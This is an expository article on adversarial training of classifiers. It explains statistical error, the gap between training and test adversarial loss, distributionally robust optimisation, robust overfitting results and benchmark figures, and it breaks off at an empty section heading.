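# Statistical error from finite data and the gap between training and test adversarial loss

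## What are training and test adversarial loss, and what is statistical error?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that it keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The usual example is an image classifier. An attacker can make it mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The applications they had in mind included driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection.

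Like any training, adversarial training uses a finite set of examples. A network may withstand nearly every attack on its training images and still fail against the same attack on new images. This gap in performance between training and new images is usually larger than in ordinary training, and researchers have tried to explain it and to bound it in advance.

### Losses on the sample and in the population

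A classifier with parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$ and predicts its label $y$. A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ scores the prediction. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate. Neural networks mostly train on cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label.

The $n$ training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ come independently from an unknown population distribution $P$, and future test examples come from $P$ as well. The empirical distribution $P_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each training example. Ordinary loss therefore has two versions:

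$$L(\theta;P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;x,y)], \qquad L(\theta;P_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Now let an adversary add a perturbation $u$ to each input, with size at most a budget $\varepsilon$ in some stated norm. In image work the norm is most often the one that lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. Adversarial loss is the loss after the worst such change, and it also has two versions:

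$$L_\varepsilon(\theta;P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+u,y)\Big], \qquad L_\varepsilon(\theta;P_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+u,y_i).$$

The population version is the test adversarial loss and the sample version is the training adversarial loss. If $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters that training returns, the adversarial generalisation gap is

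$$L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)-L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P_n).$$

Nobody can compute $L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)$ exactly, since $P$ is unknown. Experimenters estimate it on test examples that played no part in training.

A toy example shows how training and test adversarial error can differ. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, the true label is the sign of the input, and the classifier answers "positive" whenever $x$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The adversary may move an input by up to 0.1, and the training inputs are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The correct rule, $\theta=0$, has zero ordinary error on both the sample and the population. Its training adversarial error is also zero, because no training input lies within 0.1 of the threshold. But a tenth of the population does, so its test adversarial error is 10%. The training adversarial error can't reveal this,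 because it is zero for every threshold from −0.2 up to just below 0.1, while the population adversarial error over that range varies from 10% to 15%.

In this example, $P_n$ has no points between −0.3 and 0.2, where $P$ puts a quarter of its mass. This is an instance of statistical error, which *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) defines as the difference between the finite set of training points and the full data distribution. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. Statistical error is thus a property of the sample, and the gap between training and test adversarial loss is its effect on a particular trained model.

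### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest training adversarial loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+u,y_i).$$

Mądry and colleagues wrote this minimum of a maximum with $P$ in place of $P_n$. The aim is to solve the population version, but a computer can only work on the sample version.

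For a neural network even the inner maximum is hard, so training relies on a search, projected gradient descent (PGD). For one example it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original input.
2. Compute how the loss changes as each coordinate of the input changes (the gradient).
3. Move every coordinate by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
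4. Pull back any coordinate that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, then return to step 2.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values between 0 and 255, they used 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. After each search, the training procedure adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the training adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

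The loss of a perturbation found by PGD cannot exceed the true maximum. PGD therefore gives a lower bound on adversarial loss, and accuracy measured under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack.

### Three reasons why a reported training loss can be too low

Let $R$ be the loss that PGD reaches on the training sample, which is the number a training run reports, and let $D$ be the loss that the model suffers in deployment. The difference splits exactly into three parts:

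$$D-R=\underbrace{D-L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)}_{\text{mismatched conditions}}+\underbrace{L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)-L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P_n)}_{\text{finite sample}}+\underbrace{L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P_n)-R}_{\text{missed worst case}}.$$

Only the finite-sample part comes from statistical error, and only that part reliably shrinks with a larger sample from $P$.

How far an attack falls short of the worst case depends on how it searches. Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy when they attacked one MNIST network with 40 PGD steps from a single start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network went from 50.0% under 7 steps to 45.8% under 20. In each comparison the network and test images stayed the same, so the whole difference is due to the attack. It is harder to know how much a long search still misses. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times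 on each of several examples and found that the final losses were tightly bunched. This suggests that gradient-based searches miss little, though they conceded that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) accordingly warns that adversarial training does not guarantee robustness even against adversaries who stay within a given budget.

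Conditions are mismatched when deployment inputs follow a distribution other than $P$, or when the attacker does not keep to the assumed norm and budget. *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) limits the expected robustness to the specific attacker that the chosen distance and budget describe. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues remained robust at every budget up to the 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets.

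In nearly all published measurements of the gap, experimenters run PGD on both the training and test examples and subtract the resulting losses. If PGD falls short of the maximum loss by different amounts on the two sets, the measured gap differs from the true one.

### Distributionally robust optimisation and two ways to compare distributions

If the trouble is that $P$ is not $P_n$, a natural response is to prepare for many distributions near $P_n$ at once. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does this by solving

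$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$, the ambiguity set, holds all the distributions under consideration. Suppose three training examples have losses 1, 2 and 6. Their ordinary average is 3. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every reweighting that gives no example more than half the weight, the worst choice puts a half on 6 and a half on 2, and the DRO loss is 4. The idea is older than machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand.

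Most ambiguity sets in this subject are balls, made up of all distributions within some radius of $P_n$, and everything then depends on how one measures the radius. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares probabilities point by point. For distributions $A$ and $B$ on a finite set,

$$\mathrm{KL}(A,B)=\sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i},$$

and it is infinite if $A$ gives positive probability to a point to which $B$ gives none. Wasserstein distance measures movement instead. Picture the two distributions as piles of sand: the distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. A stricter variant, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, records how far the furthest-moving grain has to go under the best plan, however little sand makes that journey.

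Let $P_n$ put weight 1/2 on the point 0 and 1/2 on the point 1. Here is how three other distributions compare with it:

| Distribution $Q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_n)$ | Wasserstein | ∞-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 at 0, 1/4 at 1 | 0.144 | 0.131 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1/2 at 0, 1/2 at 1.2 | infinite | infinite | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 at 0, 0.45 at 1, 0.10 at 2 | 0.105 | infinite | 0.15 | 1 |

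Shifting one point slightly adds little to the Wasserstein distance but makes the KL divergence infinite, because KL divergence ignores how near 1.2 is to 1. The last row shows why the order of the arguments matters. Kuhn and colleagues explain that a ball defined by $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_n)\le r$ contains only reweightings of the training examples, while one defined by $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)\le r$ also contains distributions that put some mass on inputs absent from the sample, as $P$ nearly always does. But if inputs vary continuously, $P$ gives each training point probability zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,P)$ is infinite and even the second ball excludes $P$.

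### Adversarial training is already a form of DRO

Consider the ambiguity set of all distributions that one can reach from $P_n$ by moving every training input at most $\varepsilon$ and leaving labels alone. This is an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Within it, the most harmful distribution sends each input to the worst point in its own neighbourhood, and the expected loss there is the average of the individual worst cases. So

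$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]=L_\varepsilon(\theta;P_n).$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove the identity under mild conditions on the loss and the input space. *Adversarial flows* (2024) gives a version that does not allow mass to move from one label to another. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) likewise treats adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein DRO.

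Bennouna and colleagues concluded that adopting a DRO formulation does not by itself account for statistical error, because adversarial training is DRO and still suffers from robust overfitting (test adversarial loss rises while training adversarial loss falls). The four-point example shows why. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, every distribution in the ball keeps all its mass within 0.1 of −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 or 0.7. The population has 60% of its mass elsewhere, so it is not in the ball, and the worst-case loss over the ball need not be an upper bound on the population loss.

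A larger ball would contain $P$. In this example, a radius of 0.3 is enough to include $P$, and a radius of 0.4 also covers an adversary who moves inputs by 0.1. But at radius 0.4, the correct threshold, $\theta=0$, has a worst-case training error of 50%, while its true adversarial error is 10%, so the bound is valid but very loose. In practice, the radius is usually set to the attacker's budget alone. Liu and colleagues observed robust overfitting in Wasserstein DRO too, where the budget limits the average movement rather than each individual movement.

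### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

Attempts to allow for statistical error end in a certificate, a number $C$ computed from the training sample and meant to be at least as large as the test adversarial loss. No rule for computing $C$ from a finite sample can be both informative and right for every possible sample, since a sample may happen to be wildly unrepresentative. The theorems therefore take the form

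$$\Pr\big[\,L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)\le C\,\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The randomness comes from drawing the $n$ training examples. With $\delta=0.05$, if a thousand laboratories each drew their own sample from $P$, trained on it and computed $C$ by the same rule, on average at least 950 of them would get a valid certificate. A laboratory with one sample cannot tell whether its own certificate is valid. The share of test inputs that the model handles correctly is a separate quantity from this 95%, and it is reflected in $C$, not $\delta$.

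In the toy problem with $\theta=0$, four random inputs all miss the vulnerable band around the threshold with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Reporting the training adversarial error as $C$ would therefore fail in about two samples out of three. For error rates, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives a safe margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to add to the training error rate. For $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 61 percentage points with four examples and 1.2 points with ten thousand.

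That margin is valid only for a threshold fixed before anyone sees the data. Training picks $\hat\theta$ afterwards, because its training loss is low. A bound that fails on 5% of samples for each $\theta$ may fail on different samples for different $\theta$. Almost every sample could then have some $\theta$ for which the bound is false, and training tends to pick such values. Liu and colleagues therefore put "for all $\theta$" inside the probability in their theorem. On at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of samples, the bound must hold for every $\theta$ simultaneously, including the one training returns.

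## How large is the gap in practice?

Experimenters mostly measure the gap in accuracy or error rates rather than losses. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remaining share. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, defines the gap as robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, with the same ten-step PGD attack on both.

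### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that the gap widens enough during training to make the model worse. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust error on both training and test images. Each run lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, with a budget of 8/255 (8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale). They cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. In ordinary deep learning, test performance typically keeps improving as training continues, so the usual practice is to keep the final model, but here the model from shortly after the first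 cut was better.

The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes). Below, "best" is the lowest robust test error at any point in training and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
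|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the most striking but also the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network rather than training one from scratch. Its robust test error had a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last five epochs, and its ordinary test error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%. On CIFAR-10, only robustness got worse, while ordinary test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, over the same stretch of training.

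Robust overfitting is milder at smaller perturbation budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and reports that it is much milder at 2/255 than at the larger budgets in common use.

The gap depends on training error as well as test error, so it can't be read from the rise in test error between the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and the final network. Rice and colleagues plot robust training error without printing the values, but their other results put limits on the gap. Training error cannot be negative, so the final CIFAR-10 gap was at most 51.4 points. The more closely the network fits its training images, the nearer the gap is to that limit. They also report that the final network always had lower robust training error than the best checkpoint. Since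 test error rose by 8.2 points while training error fell, the gap must have widened by more than 8.2 points. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes low robust training error alongside high test error as a persistent problem.

### Why test loss can double when test error rises by eight points

Rice and colleagues observed the same pattern in loss as in error, but the two can rise at very different rates. Every misclassified example adds the same amount to the error, while its cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as $p$, the probability that the network gives to the correct label, approaches zero.

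Suppose a network at its best checkpoint classifies 57 of 100 attacked test images correctly, giving the correct class probability $p=0.6$ on each, and misclassifies 43, with $p=0.2$ on each. Its average loss is 0.98. By the end of training it misclassifies 51. If its confidence had stayed the same, the loss would be 1.07. But once a network classifies most of its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and it may also become more confident on test images it gets wrong. With $p=0.9$ on the images it gets right and $p=0.02$ on those it gets wrong, the average loss is 2.05. The error rate has risen by 8 points and the loss has roughly doubled, almost entirely because the network is more confident when it is wrong.

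A gap in cross-entropy therefore cannot be converted into a gap in error rates, and a method may shrink one gap much more than the other.

### Early stopping and the other remedies of 2020

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error. For a smaller network, a ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the checkpoint using the test set, which would bias the evaluation, would have given 46.7%.

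This undercut several years of reported progress. Researchers had reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10 for TRADES, a method that balances ordinary against robust accuracy, and this was seen as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. With the same network design and the same attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint. The TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, robust error rose to 50.6%.

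They then tried the standard cures for overfitting, all on the smaller network:

| Remedy | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on absolute size of weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared size of weights (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% |
| Cutout (masks a random patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
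| Mixup (trains on blends of two images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Rice and colleagues report two different final figures for the ℓ2 penalty, and both are worse than the result for early stopping. Heavier penalties closed the gap between the training and test curves almost completely, but only because the network fitted its training images badly. Its final test error was higher than under a lighter penalty.

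Wider networks had lower best and final robust error, but the error still rose from its best value by the end of training. Doubling the width of the main CIFAR-10 network reduced the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping. They came from a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and an ordinary classifier supplied their labels. Severe robust overfitting disappeared, but the choice of checkpoint still mattered because robust test error varied across a range of almost 10 percentage points from epoch to epoch, even after training error had levelled off.

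### Benchmark scores in 2026

Most current results refer to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all its adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The leading entries were:

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
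|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Rice and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 checkpoint, trained with the extra images, had a robust accuracy of 59.8% under PGD. PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the leading model improves on that checkpoint by at least 15 points. Progress on the leaderboard has since slowed. Its newest entry dates from 2024, as Bunzel notes, and the top three models all use MeanSparse, a technique published that year.

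None of these numbers is an adversarial generalisation gap. The 18-point difference between 93.6% and 75.28% compares accuracy on the same test images with and without an attack. RobustBench does not record robust accuracy on training images, so its results cannot show whether a model improved by generalising better or by fitting its training data better.

### Does more data shrink the gap?

Recent gains come mainly from generated data. Developers train a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on the CIFAR-10 training images, use it to generate millions more, and run adversarial training on those. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. In their comparison, CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.27% with no generated images, 63.35% with 1 million,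 67.31% with 20 million and 71.31% with 50 million.

The networks and training times differ between those runs, so the extra data can't account for all of the improvement. Two comparisons within the same study keep the network fixed. Doubling one network's training on 1 million images from 400 to 800 epochs raised it from 63.35% to 63.96%, and it reached 67.31% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs. The small gain from longer training alone suggests that most of the later gain came from the additional images. On ImageNet, adding 4 million generated images raised one network from 49.40% to 54.34% and another from 51.62% to 54.88%.

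Huang and colleagues also guided the classifier with the diffusion model's internal representations of each image. This added 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 without generated images, but only 0.55 to 1.27 points with 1, 20 or 50 million. Their best CIFAR-10 score, 72.03%, is still below the 2024 leader's.

Test scores alone can't establish how far the gap itself has shrunk. There is, however, a way to see which part of it generated data can remove. Let $G$ be the distribution from which the generator draws its images and $G_m$ the empirical distribution of the $m$ images that it actually produced. For a classifier trained only on those,

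$$L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)-L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;G_m)=\underbrace{L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)-L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;G)}_{\text{imperfect generator}}+\underbrace{L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;G)-L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;G_m)}_{\text{finite generated sample}}.$$

Generating more images shrinks the second part towards zero but doesn't change the first. The generator was trained only on the original 50,000 images from $P$, so the statistical error from that finite sample is now in the generator instead of the classifier's training set.

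Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made it possible to estimate what each part costs. They trained eight networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and with rare exceptions each network saw each image only once. A network trained like this has almost no chance to memorise, so the finite-sample part is close to zero. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts test loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$. For a perfect generator it reads

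$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but neither change lowers the floor, $E$. Both $B$ and $E$ change when the generator is imperfect. The loss here combines ordinary and adversarial loss on real test images. For one of the better generators, the floor with unlimited images is estimated at 0.55 under one version of the law and 0.56 under another. With a perfect generator, the estimates fall to 0.52 and 0.48 respectively. By these estimates, imperfect images add between 0.03 and 0.08 to the loss, and about 0.5 would remain even with unlimited real data. The estimates for a perfect generator extrapolate beyond the data used in training, and the floor applies to one family of networks and one training method.

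The fitted law also guided the choice of network and dataset sizes, and the best model reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Extrapolated further, the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the best model.

Part of that ceiling comes from the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues had three of their team members classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. If people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%. With the help of GPT-4's answers, they judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had hidden the object or made it look like another class. Excluding those images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three judges from one laboratory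 are too few for a precise figure, but it is clear enough that some test adversarial error at a budget of 8/255 would remain with any amount of data. That error should not count as a failure to generalise.

### Language models and changes of attack

For language models, it is easy to confuse the gap with the effect of a new attack. Suppose developers train a model to refuse harmful requests disguised by one attack, then test it on held-out requests disguised by another. The rise in loss from training to test combines the finite-sample part with the effect of changing the attack. To separate them, the developers could apply the old attack to new requests from the same source, which measures the finite-sample part, and then run the new attack on those same requests to see how much the change of attack adds. Collecting more requests and disguising them with the old attack reduces only the finite-sample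 part. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise treats a mismatch between training and test attacks as a separate problem from failure to generalise beyond the training sample.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust, whereas ordinary accuracy improves consistently with size. Because this finding concerns the number of parameters rather than the number of training prompts, it does not settle how much of the gap comes from finite data.

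A gap caused by a change of population can also be mistaken for one caused by finite data. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), which studies models that link images to text, compares robustness on the classes used in training with robustness on new classes, and calls the difference "robust generalization overfitting". Averaged over 11 datasets at a budget of 4/255, its method has a robust accuracy of 27.48% on the trained classes and 15.65% on the new ones. This 12-point drop does not measure statistical error, because more images of the trained classes would not bring the new classes into the training distribution. Most of the drop is also not specific to attacks, since ordinary accuracy falls from 60.04% to 38.98%, and robust accuracy is 46% of ordinary accuracy on the trained classes and 40% on the new ones.

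## Why does adversarial training overfit more than ordinary training?

Choosing parameters for their low loss on a sample makes that loss underestimate the loss on new data. This happens with or without an adversary, but an adversary usually widens the gap. To explain why, Bennouna and colleagues prove a theorem that splits the adversarial gap into an ordinary overfitting gap and an extra amount due to the adversary. Others have looked for the cause in how training proceeds, especially in the learning rate and the examples that are hardest for networks to fit.

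### Why ordinary fitting is optimistic

Draw two independent samples of size $n$ from $P$, with empirical distributions $P_n$ and $P_n'$. Let $\hat\theta$ have the lowest possible ordinary loss on $P_n$, and $\hat\theta'$ the lowest possible on $P_n'$. Averaging over both draws,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat\theta;P)=\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat\theta;P_n')\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat\theta';P_n')=\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat\theta;P_n).$$

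The left end is the expected test loss and the right end is the expected training loss. The equality on the left holds because $\hat\theta$ does not depend on $P_n'$, so the examples in $P_n'$ serve as test examples. The inequality holds because $\hat\theta'$ minimizes the loss on $P_n'$. The last step holds because both samples are drawn from $P$ in the same way, so training and evaluating on either one gives the same expected loss.

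This argument does not depend on the form of the loss, so the expected adversarial gap cannot be negative either, provided that training finds the true minimum. The argument does not establish whether the adversarial gap or the ordinary gap is larger.

### Splitting the adversarial gap in two

Let $A(Q,\theta)$ be the distribution that results when the adversary attacks every example in $Q$ in the way that is worst for the model $\theta$, so that $L_\varepsilon(\theta;Q)=L(\theta;A(Q,\theta))$. From here on, $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta'$ minimise adversarial loss on $P_n$ and $P_n'$. The proof by Bennouna and colleagues runs as follows:

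1. As before, $P_n'$ can stand in for the population when the model is $\hat\theta$. The expected test adversarial loss is therefore $\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat\theta;A(P_n',\hat\theta))$.
2. Swapping the samples turns the expected training adversarial loss into $\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat\theta';A(P_n',\hat\theta'))$.
3. Subtract the training loss from the test loss, then add and subtract the loss of $\hat\theta$ on attacks aimed at $\hat\theta'$. The expected gap becomes

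$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat\theta;A(P_n',\hat\theta))-L(\hat\theta;A(P_n',\hat\theta'))\big]}_{\text{adversary shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat\theta;A(P_n',\hat\theta'))-L(\hat\theta';A(P_n',\hat\theta'))\big]}_{\text{ordinary gap on attacked data}}.$$

4. The adversary shift cannot be negative, because $A(P_n',\hat\theta)$ is by definition the most damaging attack on $\hat\theta$.
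5. Now assume that each trained model and its worst-case attack form a saddle point: the attack is the worst for the model, and the model is the best for that attack even if the attack stays fixed. An ordinary fit to the attacked version of $P_n'$ would then return $\hat\theta'$, and an ordinary fit to the attacked version of $P_n$ would return $\hat\theta$. The other term is therefore the overfitting gap of ordinary training on attacked samples.

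The adversary shift compares two attacks on the same model and the same examples, one designed against that model and the other against a model trained on a different sample. Bennouna and colleagues interpret a large shift as a sign that the model has adapted too closely to the particular perturbations used in its training. One could estimate the shift by training two networks on separate samples, attacking the second network on its own training images, and measuring how much less those attacks raise the first network's loss than attacks designed against it.

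### An example with one draw

Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal variable with standard deviation $s$ from a single draw $z$, under the squared loss $(\theta-z)^2$. Ordinary training gives $\theta=z$, with zero training loss. A new draw $z'$ differs from $z$ by a normal variable with variance $2s^2$, so the expected test loss and the expected gap between training and test loss are both $2s^2$.

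Now let an adversary move each point by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst move is always away from the estimate, which makes the loss $(|\theta-z|+\varepsilon)^2$. The best estimate is still $z$, and the training adversarial loss is $\varepsilon^2$. On a new draw, the expected adversarial loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big(|z-z'|+\varepsilon\big)^2=2s^2+2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}|z-z'|+\varepsilon^2=2s^2+\frac{4\varepsilon s}{\sqrt\pi}+\varepsilon^2.$$

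Subtracting $\varepsilon^2$ leaves a gap of $2s^2+4\varepsilon s/\sqrt\pi$. With $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the gap is $2+1.13=3.13$, more than 50% larger than the ordinary gap of $2$.

This example shows both parts of the theorem. Against the estimate $z'$, the adversary gains equally from moving the point $z'$ up or down. A saddle point requires half the weight at $z'+\varepsilon$ and half at $z'-\varepsilon$, because $z'$ is then also the best ordinary fit to the attacked data. The expected loss of the estimate $z$ under this attack is $2s^2+\varepsilon^2$, which gives an ordinary gap of $2s^2$. But an adversary who knows that the estimate is $z$ puts all the weight on the side further from $z$, which adds an adversary shift of $4\varepsilon s/\sqrt\pi$. This shift is larger than the ordinary gap once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $0.89s$.

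### What the theorem leaves open

The saddle-point assumption holds when the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression, but it may not hold for neural networks. Suppose a model has only two settings, and the adversary can defeat either one but needs a different perturbation for each. Whichever setting training picks, the adversarial loss is 1 on both the sample and the population, so the gap is zero. If two samples lead to different settings half the time, the adversary shift is 1/2, and the term that should be an ordinary gap is −1/2. A large adversary shift in a network is therefore not proof that the adversary widened the gap.

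Randomising restores the saddle point in this example. If the model chooses its setting by a coin toss after the adversary has committed to a perturbation, it loses only half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves a general version in which both classifier and attacker may randomise, but adversarial training normally returns a single network. Bennouna and colleagues suggest that the assumption may hold approximately for networks, citing *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020), which proves that approximate equilibria exist for a large class of parametrised games. However, the 2020 paper also describes adversarial training as a game in which the attacker moves after seeing the classifier, and such a game can have a solution without a saddle point.

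Even for convex losses, the theorem is weaker than its usual summary, because it compares adversarial training with ordinary training on attacked data, not on the original data. Bennouna and colleagues take it as evidence that adversarial training generalises worse than ordinary training, but the choice of data can matter. Suppose a model predicts $y$ by $\theta x$ under squared loss, with every $x$ strictly between −1 and 1, and the adversary can move $x$ by up to 1. The adversarial loss on an example is $(|y-\theta x|+|\theta|)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=0$ whatever the sample. The adversary is strong enough to make the inputs useless, so training always returns zero and cannot overfit. The expected adversarial gap is therefore zero, while an ordinary fit to the same data has a positive expected gap if the labels are noisy.

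The theorem also describes only the exact minimum of the training loss, not the many epochs over which a network approaches it. It therefore cannot explain why robust test error started to rise just after the learning rate was cut in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

### The learning rate and the balance between model and attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, start from that timing and treat training as a contest between an attacker, who searches for perturbations, and a trainer, who adjusts the network. While the learning rate stays high, the two remain balanced and robust accuracy on the training images levels off. Cutting the rate lets the trainer make fine local adjustments, and the network begins to fit attacked images it had been misclassifying.

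They explain the harm through non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose the attacker adds a faint cat-like pattern to a training picture of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. After the cut, the network fits this picture by learning to predict "dog" when that pattern appears. This rule is false in general, so an attacker can exploit it on a test picture of a cat by adding more of a cat-like pattern to make the network predict "dog".

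This account predicts that if attacks often made the network classify training images of dogs as cats before the learning rate was cut, the network should misclassify more attacked test images of cats as dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation on CIFAR-10. It grew after the learning rate was cut and stayed close to zero when the rate remained constant. They also saved attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. Later versions of the network classified most of these images correctly after a cut, but fewer than 25% without one.

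A controlled comparison gives more direct evidence that the learning rate matters. Robust overfitting began whenever the researchers cut the learning rate, and it became steadily worse as they increased the cut from a factor of 1 to a factor of 20. Without a cut, it did not appear by the end of training. But a network trained without a cut also fits its training images much less closely. The comparison shows that the cut makes overfitting possible, but not whether the damage comes from fitting non-robust features in general or a few difficult images.

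### Memorising hard examples

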